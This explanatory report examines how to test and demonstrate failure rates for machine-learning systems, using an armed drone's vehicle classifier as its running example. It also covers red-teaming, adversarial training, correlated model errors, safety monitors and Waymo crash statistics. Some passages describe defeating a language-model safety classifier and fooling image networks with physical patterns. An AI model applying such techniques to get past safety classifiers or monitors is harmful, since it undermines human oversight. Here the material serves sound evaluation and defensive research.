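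To sample fewer answers, they changed the model's internal signals to make it refuse less often, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original was to give it. This matched the results of random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably apply to another.

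Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by adjusting the model's weights until the event became common. They tested more than 300 events on two small models, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For single words rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even with the training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for such words were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is impressive for so few samples, but too rough to distinguish a probability of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million.

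Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen word, because the researchers could calculate its true probability another way. Random sampling would take about 100 billion runs to check an estimate of one in a billion to within 10%. Success with words doesn't establish that the method works as well for complicated failures, such as an AI agent deleting a database.

Another approach extrapolates from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful output and fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale. They then extended the line to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set was to produce a harmful output. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The large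 set contained the same kinds of request as the small one, and the researchers did not test opponents who adapt to the model.

In all of these experiments except some of the forecasts, the randomness comes from the model's choice of words. A drone's network normally gives the same label to the same picture, so whether it fails depends on what the camera happens to see. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies this kind of problem in small language models, for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs often found none that produced the output, and so estimated its probability as zero. Another method avoided zeros by recombining the model's internal signals, but tended to overestimate. The paper's own method, a form of subset simulation, was less biased, but the overestimating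 method scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily. An overestimating method is therefore safer for approving a weapon, while a less biased one is better for comparing two versions of a network.

Importance sampling also needs the probability of each test case in ordinary use. A language model gives the exact probability of its answers, word by word, but nobody knows the probability of a particular photograph of a road. Parulekar and Liu work around this by fitting a statistical model to the network's internal signals, which biases the result if the fit is poor. The drone's developers could calculate exact weights in a simulator, where they set the probabilities themselves, but the result would depend on how realistic those probabilities are.

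### Hostile teams and adversarial training

A red team can look for failures that no simulator reproduces. Its members get access to the system, try to make it fail, and record each failure and how long it took to find. In adversarial training, developers add the inputs that caused these failures to the training data with the correct labels, retrain the model, and let the team attack it again.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but got past the classifier, at first unaided and later with a tool that suggested replacement words. The researchers also used a language model to paraphrase the successful attacks.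 Training the classifier on all of these passages raised the time contractors needed to find a new failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

Random testing could not detect this improvement. Among about 100,000 randomly drawn passages, 2,447 were injurious, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. Both also blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages, because the researchers had set a very strict threshold. That hardly affected the quality of the stories, since the model writing them could produce another continuation. A drone with an equally strict threshold might fail to attack many real targets, and it could not replace them as the model replaced blocked passages.

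The time needed to find a failure also depends on who is looking. Redwood's own researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors did, partly because they used different tricks. The classifier had only 304 million weights, so the number of minutes is mainly of historical interest. Jones and colleagues warn that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others because the searchers look in the wrong place.

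### When an opponent chooses the inputs

An enemy can make rare cases common, and then the average failure rate no longer predicts how often the system will fail. Two networks might each mistake 1 in 100,000 civilian vehicles for military ones, so a random test would give them the same score. The first fails on scattered combinations of light, angle and dirt that nobody can reproduce. The second fails whenever a vehicle has a certain pattern on its roof. If an enemy paints that pattern on 50 buses, the second network will mistake all 50 for military vehicles, while the first will probably mistake none.

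When a system will face an opponent, developers need to know how long a capable team takes to find a repeatable failure, how often attempts to trigger it succeed on real vehicles, and how quickly they can repair it.

A physical attack on image recognition changes the object itself, for example with paint, stickers, netting or added parts, whereas the best-known attacks make tiny changes to the pixels of a digital photograph. Physical attacks are harder to carry out because they have to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. However, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) note in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that attackers don't need to keep their changes imperceptible as long as they fool the detector. They also suggest that a system may be practical to defend if outsiders can only submit inputs and see the results. Armies cannot count on restricting access in this way,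 because an enemy may recover a crashed drone and copy its network.

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues judged that defences were struggling to keep up with attacks. Results from 2026 are still far from near-perfect reliability, at least against small changes to pixels. Even for the best of Konstantin Kaulen's networks, a verifier could prove for only about two-thirds of simple images that such changes would not alter the correct label. The network may also resist attacks on some of the other images, since a verifier can fail to find a proof that exists. The result does not measure resistance to paint or stickers.

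Adversarial training can teach a network to handle known patterns, but the enemy can respond with a new one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest comparing several sensors, since an image altered to fool a camera may not match what the other sensors record. For instance, paint that makes a bus look like a rocket launcher to a camera may leave its heat and radar signatures unchanged.

The drone's developers can test a defence by giving a red team a copy of the network, several real buses and a few weeks. The team should know how the defence works, because an enemy may find out. If the team finds a paint scheme that makes the network classify the buses as military from most angles, the developers need to fix that failure before the drone flies, even if the network made no mistakes on a million ordinary buses.

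## How much testing is needed to prove a failure rate

If a red team finds no failures, the drone's developers still don't know how often the network fails. Random testing takes 10 million vehicles to measure a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%, but far fewer to show only that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000.

### The 3/*n* rule

Suppose the network mistakes each civilian vehicle for a military one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no false alarms among *n* vehicles is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the developers see none, they can ask how high *p* would have to be for such a clean result to have only a 5% chance:

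(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the 95% confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at that confidence level. The drone's limit of 1 in 100,000 came from tolerating one wrongful attack in 100 when one object in 1,000 is a lawful target. To show that the network meets this limit, the developers must test it on 300,000 vehicles without a false alarm, or 460,000 for 99% confidence.

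*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that "95% confidence" means software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that this particular network has a 95% chance of being good. If an army tests 100 networks that are all slightly worse than the limit, about five will pass despite being too dangerous to use.

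The test can also fail networks that meet the requirement. A network with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 200,000, half the limit, has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm among 300,000 vehicles. At a rate of 1 in a million, the chance is still 26%. To be 95% sure of passing, the developers need a network with a rate of about 1 in 6 million, 60 times better than the requirement.

### After a false alarm

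One false alarm does not prove that the network misses its target, but it makes the proof longer.

| False alarms in the test | Vehicles needed to show a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |
| 10 | 1.7 million |

These figures assume that the developers chose the length of the test in advance. If they plan for 300,000 vehicles but extend the test to 474,000 after seeing one false alarm, a network whose false-alarm rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, and each further extension raises it again.

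Suppose the network mistakes a dusty minibus for a military vehicle after 100,000 tests without an error, and the developers retrain it on more dusty minibuses to fix the fault. Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so it may correct this error but cause new ones with ambulances. The earlier tests were of the old network, so the obvious response is to start testing again from zero.

Starting the test again after a repair erases the failure from the record. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a more cautious rule that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997, which counts both the failure and the successes and assumes that the repair changed nothing. In one of their examples, software must handle 4,602 demands without failure, or 9,229 in total if it fails once. If the failure comes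 on demand 1,000, starting again requires 4,602 more demands without failure, while the cautious rule requires 8,229.

After an early failure like the minibus, the cautious rule requires testing the drone on 374,000 more vehicles, while a fresh start requires 300,000. If the failure comes after about vehicle 174,000, the fresh start requires more testing than the cautious rule. A careful assessor would use whichever number is larger.

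### Thirty flights are not 300,000 trials

Thirty error-free sorties do not provide the 300,000 independent trials needed, even though the drone's software labels 10,000 objects in each, nearly all of them civilian. All the objects in a sortie share the same weather, light and camera, so a network that mistakes one bus for a rocket launcher in low evening sun will probably mistake others that evening.

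Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if results within a sortie are independent, and 1 if the network gets either everything in a sortie right or everything wrong. With *m* objects in each sortie, *n* objects are worth about this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of only 0.01, the 300,000 objects provide as much evidence as about 3,000 independent ones (300,000/101). The bound on the failure rate therefore weakens from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

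A correlation this small matters because false alarms are rare. If the overall rate is 1 in 100,000 and the correlation is 0.01, then after one false alarm in a sortie, every other object in that sortie has about a 1% chance of causing another. The false alarms therefore come roughly 100 at a time, on about one sortie in 1,000. A network with this fault has a 97% chance of completing 30 sorties without a false alarm. The developers would need about 3,000 clean sorties to show that the network meets the limit.

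Making each flight longer adds little evidence. At this correlation, a flight over 1,000 objects gives as much evidence as 91 independent objects, a flight over 10,000 gives as much as 99, and no flight can give more than 100 independent objects would. It is better to make many short flights on different days, over different roads and with different cameras. A test with no failures does not reveal the correlation, because there are no failures to cluster. The developers have to estimate it from the false alarms of earlier versions, or from how much the scores of civilian vehicles rise and fall together from one flight to the next.

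*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives reasons why failures cluster. Inputs that cause failures often lie close together, so a system that encounters one often encounters others soon after. One failure can corrupt a program's memory and cause another. Conditions can also get steadily worse, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

In the most extreme case, one failure is always followed by another, and the whole test provides only as much evidence as a single trial. Salako and Zhao calculate that software with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

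They also studied assessors who think the tests are probably independent but allow a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, the assessors' confidence grows during the first tests and then falls towards zero, even if the system never fails a test. It falls because, after a very long run of perfect results, the assessors have to take seriously the possibility that the tests are too easy or that whatever checks the answers is broken.

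### Rates that are too low to test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails.

| Copies on test | Average time until the first failure |
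|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. The 3/*n* rule requires a failure-free test three times as long as the average time to one failure, which would take about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs in service but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average testing time falls to 1.3 years. This exception partly applies to the drone's network, because a computer can run it on 300,000 stored pictures in minutes. But somebody has to establish the right answer for each picture, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking answers often makes a test much slower than real operation.

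With a reliability-growth model, engineers test a program, fix each bug they find, and use the trend in the failure rate to estimate the rate after the latest fix. This avoids a long test of the final version, but finding enough bugs to reach a very low failure rate can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On the line they fitted, each fix cut the rate about fourfold, and 23 fixes would meet the 10⁻⁹ requirement. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 100 trillion inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

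The models are more useful for a target of 1 in 100,000. If the drone's network starts with one false alarm in 100 vehicles and each fix cuts the rate fourfold, five fixes are enough. Finding the five faults takes about 34,000 vehicles on average, about a ninth of the 300,000 needed for a proof. However, this saving depends on assuming that the last fix worked as well as the earlier ones, which is what the test should establish. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept such forecasts for planning tests of driverless cars but not as a direct basis for safety decisions.

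Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor has no other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failure has only about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing.

The same result follows for the drone if the assessor initially treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean results, the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). A network that has passed the test with 300,000 vehicles therefore has a 50% chance of getting the next 300,000 right. A fleet of 100 drones encounters about a million objects a day, so it has only a 23% chance of completing its first day without a false alarm. To justify a much higher probability, the assessor needs evidence from outside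 the test.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference can include such evidence. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every range of rates, and nobody has good grounds for so many numbers. When a test contains few or no failures, the result can depend heavily on probabilities the assessor had to guess.

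In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Zhao and colleagues use two beliefs. The first is a probability *θ* that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal *ε*, which is stricter than the rate *b* that the assessor wants to prove. The second is a minimum failure rate, since even perfect software cannot prevent every tyre or engine failure. Many priors are consistent with these beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test.

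When the test contains no failures, the worst case is easy to describe. It puts the whole probability *θ* on the goal itself, because that is the good system least likely to pass. It puts the remaining probability just above *b*, because that is the bad system most likely to pass. After *n* clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most *b* is at least:

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

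Suppose the drone's assessor is 90% sure before the test that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in a million, and wants to show it is at most 1 in 100,000. A network with a rate of 1 in a million has a 92% chance of raising no false alarms over 83,000 vehicles. That chance falls to 44% if the rate is just above 1 in 100,000. After a test with no false alarms, the assessor's confidence that the network meets the 1 in 100,000 limit is 0.9 × 0.92 divided by (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44), or 95%.

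Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars. They wanted to show that the cars have at most 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, the rate for American drivers in 2013, and set the goal at a hundredth of that rate. The table gives their results for prior beliefs of 90% and 10%. The figures for the drone and for a belief of 50% come from the same formula.

| Belief before the test that the goal has been met | Clean vehicles for the drone | Miles without a death for the cars |
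|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 | 69 million |
| 50% | 327,000 | 273 million |
| 10% | 571,000 | 476 million |
| No prior belief used (3/*n* rule) | 300,000 | 275 million |

A strong prior belief cuts the testing needed by about three-quarters, while a weak one increases it. With only these two beliefs, no amount of failure-free driving can justify confidence in a rate below the goal.

The reduction in testing is justified only if there is good reason for the 90% confidence. In a car, that confidence could come from a simple safety system that uses no machine learning and can stop the car. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods and look up how often similar systems turned out to have faults. A drone's image network has no comparable record, so an assessor who claims to be 90% sure that it is ten times better than required is assuming most of what the testing is supposed to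 establish.

Dong and colleagues, including researchers from Britain's defence laboratory, offer one possible source of prior beliefs. Their method estimates how often a network misclassifies inputs in small regions around known examples, and weights each region by how often inputs from it occur in use. They tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles, among other cases. The estimate depends on the operational profile, so a mistake about how common ambulances are would affect the prior as well as the test.

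Conservative inference also gives the test mileage a software update needs. Suppose one version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the next version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, which would be hard to justify for a retrained neural network, it needs 19 million. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the first version needed, because the assessor has a strong belief about the first version's safety but knows the second only by comparison.

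Earlier work had solved problems of this kind one by one. In November 2025, Salako and Muhammad published a general solution to the common problem of working out how likely a system is to handle its next *m* demands without failure. The assessor can state beliefs about any number of ranges of failure rates, and the solution still applies if the system failed during testing.

Their comparison shows how much more testing a cautious assessor can need. To be 99% confident that the next 46 demands will succeed, an assessor whose prior treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who uses only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates needs 46,861 in the worst case. With nine failures, the totals rise to 46,239 and 245,460. Both assessors start 99.99% sure that the failure rate is above 1 in 10,000, which is too pessimistic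 for carefully built software.

If the assessor's beliefs are too vague, a single failure can make it impossible to prove the failure rate. When those beliefs distinguish only two ranges of rates, the worst case after a failure is a system that fails almost every time, and no number of later successes rules it out. The solution also assumes that trials are independent, and Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can have a large effect.

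### Driverless cars as a test of the method

The 275 million miles in the table come from a 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and it would be enough only if they killed no one. According to Zhao and colleagues, the study's estimate of the distance needed to show a death rate 20% lower than human drivers' was about 5 billion miles.

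The first of those distances is now within reach. Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting every crash regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
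| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The reduction in injury crashes is too large to be luck. Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes with an injury, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers are about 3 and 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and its long-run average over that distance is eight of these serious crashes, that is still 86% fewer than for human drivers.

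The improvement is uneven. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Results for single cities can also mislead. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles it drove there. Cars no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

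Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Its main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three fatal events over the same distance. If Waymo had none, the 95% upper bound on its fatal-event rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. With one, the bound would be 1.7, and with two it would be 2.3. Fewer serious crashes probably mean fewer deaths, but that is an inference from injuries, not a measured death rate. The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the system doesn't change, but Waymo approves new versions of its software over time.

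### Objections to the human baseline

American drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate when comparing its cars with human drivers. The correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures than they are.

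Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober and attentive driver is a harder standard, but nobody has good local figures for how many miles such people drive. Waymo argues that the average is the right comparison for judging how its cars change the safety of a city's roads, but it is the wrong one for a sober person deciding whether to take a taxi or drive home.

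The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures for human drivers leave out motorways, and the cities get little snow. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

Waymo produced these comparisons itself, but it bases them on crash reports that federal regulators require, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. An independent study counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo says its crash record is not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough. It decides that before each release,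 using other evidence as well.

### What weapons programmes could match

To measure its drones' false-alarm rate, an army can fly them unarmed, let the network label everything it detects, and record each vehicle it would have attacked. Aegis crews already do something similar when they switch on their firing rules while a hardware lock cuts power to the weapons. An army cannot learn the rate by putting armed drones into service and counting the harm, as Waymo did to learn its crash rate.

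Testing for a limit of 1 in 100,000 is practical. A hundred drones flying once a day could complete the 3,000 sorties in a month. With ten real targets per sortie, people would have to check about 30,000 "military" labels, or 1,000 a day.

On its own territory, an army can easily check whether a vehicle was an ambulance by sending a soldier to look, but it often cannot do this in enemy territory. Results from a month of testing over peaceful roads are also weak evidence of how a system will perform after a battle, when there are burnt-out trucks and crowded buses on the roads.

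The army can test a retrained network on stored recordings of all 3,000 sorties without flying them again, because the network's labels do not change what the camera saw. As with any final test set, an outside body should keep the recordings and report only whether the network passed. It would also need new recordings whenever the vehicles or the conditions changed.

A complete weapon is harder to test when it is expensive to fire. Thirty live firings of a missile without a failure show only that its failure rate is below about 10%. Developers can test the missile's recognition software on far more recordings, but those tests don't detect faults in the launcher, the fuse or the crew's procedures.

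A stricter limit quickly becomes impossible to prove by flying. To limit a fleet of 100 drones to one wrongful engagement a year, the false-alarm rate could be no higher than 1 in 365 million vehicles. Proving that rate takes about 1.1 billion independent vehicles without a false alarm. If each sortie still counts as only 99 independent vehicles, the fleet would have to fly 11 million sorties, which would take about 300 years. An army that wants such a rate has to combine several safeguards, each with a permitted failure rate high enough to test, and show that they rarely fail together.

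## Designing the system so that one wrong output does not kill

Suppose the drone attacks a vehicle only when two networks, one using camera images and the other using heat images, both classify it as military. Each network mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same vehicle once in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Showing the one-in-a-million rate directly takes a test on 3 million civilian vehicles without a false alarm, whereas showing the 1-in-1,000 rate takes 3,000 for each network.

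If two networks each get 1 in 1,000 vehicles wrong, they will both be wrong on only one in a million, provided their errors are independent. Suppose, however, that the same people labelled both sets of training images and mistook one model of ambulance for an army truck. Both networks would learn the same mistake. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several parts fail together. If 5% of each network's errors have a shared cause, both will be wrong on 5% of 1 in 1,000 vehicles, or about 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times as often as if their errors were independent.

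Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between the errors is *ρ*, the probability that both are wrong is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

With both error rates at 0.001 and a correlation of 0.05, the first term, for independent errors, is one in a million and the second, for correlated errors, is about 50 in a million, so almost all of the risk comes from the correlation. A third network would reduce the independent part to one in a billion but would not protect against a cause that makes all three fail. Cutting both networks' error rates tenfold helps more, because they would then fail together about once in 200,000 vehicles if 5% of their errors were still shared.

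Requiring agreement also costs targets. If each network detects 95% of real targets and their misses are independent, both detect only 90%.

Developers cannot assume that the two networks rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli (1991) point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that joint failures have to be as rare as the failures permitted for the whole system, so proving that they are that rare takes just as much testing. To show that the heat network repeats at most 1% of the camera network's false alarms, the drone's developers need about 300 camera false alarms that the heat network gets right. Collecting them takes about 300,000 vehicles, as many as they would need to prove a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a single network.

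### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers once hoped that programmers working separately would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Using the same specification, each student wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

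Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, several students forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The specification was clear on this, but the students found the same piece of geometry difficult.

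Programs written by AI coding agents also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents built on 23 models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected from independent failures. Many had used the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents often failed on the same inputs.

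Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs per million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one. Multiplying the failure rates would therefore have overstated the benefit of voting several hundredfold.

### How often AI models share mistakes

Trained models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

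Gorbett and colleagues used the internal signals of 15 language models to judge whether statements were true. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. If the drone's two networks had these correlations, they would fail together about once in 2,800 or 3,800 vehicles, so the second network would cut the failure rate only three- or fourfold. The language models were wrong far more often than 1 in 1,000, so these correlations suggest that the drone's networks could fail together but can't be used to estimate how often.

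Correlations between pairs of models can underestimate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in one test failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

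Image detectors are closer to the drone's task. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested five different detectors on scenes from a driving simulator. The first was wrong on 19.4% of objects, counting both misses and false detections, and all five were wrong on 4.4%. If all five had the first one's error rate and erred independently, they would all have been wrong on 0.03%. One detector given pictures from five cameras was wrong on 9.7% of objects in all five pictures, so using different models helped more than using different viewpoints. But accepting only objects that all five models reported lowered a standard detection score from 0.522 to 0.410.

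A heat sensor and a camera should share fewer errors than five neural networks that receive the same image. But both still rely on the developers' definition of a target, so if that definition includes army ambulances, adding a second sensor will not protect the ambulances.

### A simple program with a veto

For programs that must meet deadlines, Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, propose pairing a complex program with one so simple that engineers can argue it has no faults at all. Engineers can then multiply the complex program's failure rate by the probability that the simple one contains any fault, because whether the simple program has a fault does not depend on which input makes the complex one fail. They cannot safely multiply the failure rates of two imperfect programs, since the same input may make both fail.

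If the complex program fails once in 1,000 times and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is faulty, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 times on average. This average combines a 99% chance that the pair never fails with a 1% chance that every drone in the fleet has the same faulty veto program and may fail as often as once in 1,000 times.

On the drone, the simple program would be the release code, which blocks strikes on any target outside a marked area. It could also block strikes on any vehicle that a laser measures as longer than nine metres. This would protect full-size buses even if the network misclassified them, but it would also protect the longest rocket launchers. It would not protect ambulances, which are shorter, so the low rate applies only to errors that the veto covers.

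Vetoes need safety margins, which rule out some valid targets. If satellite navigation can be wrong by 20 metres, the code has to reject targets within 20 metres of the boundary, which excludes 8% of an area one kilometre square. The veto also fails if someone enters the wrong boundary. Burns and Littlewood make the same reservation about deadlines, because two programs that both meet a deadline will still fail together if the deadline was too lax.

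### Refusing to decide

A network can also leave a vehicle unclassified. If the drone attacks at a score of 5 or more, its developers can raise the threshold to 6 and treat scores from 5 up to 6 as undecided. Suppose this removes 80% of the false alarms, which cuts their rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, but also removes 10% of the real targets. Raising the threshold again may achieve less, because the remaining errors have the highest scores.

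Developers can train a separate monitor to judge when the network is likely to fail. Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built one for software that finds people in photographs, which a drone would need to do to notice civilians beside a target. Without the monitor, the software found 64.3% of the people. When the monitor rejected doubtful images, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the software found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images and still missed about one in six.

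Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, such as a type of vehicle missing from the training data. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) treats unfamiliar inputs separately from ordinary errors. The distinction matters because a network can misclassify a common white bus in clear daylight, and a monitor for unfamiliar objects will not raise an alarm. The monitor may also raise an alarm for a tank in new camouflage that the network classified correctly, and the drone then loses a target.

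A monitor can also check for the wrong kind of error. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) examined a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by estimating its position on the runway. Some small errors in the estimate grew until the aircraft left its safe path, and a monitor that compared several networks did not predict these failures accurately. Similarly, the drone's network might label a tank correctly but place it three metres to the left, where a taxi is parked.

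### Limits on area, time, targets and shots

Operating limits work even when nobody can tell that an output is wrong.

| Limit | Harm it prevents | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks on traffic elsewhere | Targets escape across the boundary | Refugees enter the area, or an enemy falsifies the drone's position |
| Time | Attacks after the battle has moved on | Drones return with unused weapons | Civilians return before the time is up |
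| Target type | Attacks on vehicles that are not on a short list | The enemy switches to unlisted vehicles | A civilian vehicle resembles a listed one |
| Number of shots | A long series of wrongful attacks | Later targets have to wait | Many drones fire their first shot at once |

Limiting where and when the drones operate can also relax the requirement on the network. If the army confines the drones to places where targets are ten times as common, the permissible false-alarm rate is about ten times higher. The army then has to know when the traffic changes and withdraw the drones.

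A limit on shots does not lower the failure rate, but it caps the damage. Suppose a hidden flaw makes 1,000 drones each attack one wrong target on the same day. A limit of one shot per drone would not prevent any of these attacks. A fleet-wide rule that stops all drones after ten attacks, until a person has examined the pictures, would prevent 990 of them if the drones could report fast enough. However, an enemy could trigger the stop with ten cheap decoys. The rule also depends on a working radio link, so each drone needs a small number of attacks it may make while the link is jammed. Across the fleet, these can again add up to 1,000 attacks.

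### San Francisco's power cut

A single machine can usually wait for help safely. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, a precaution the company introduced when its fleet was small. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

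At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their normal volume, and cars stood at intersections waiting for answers. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

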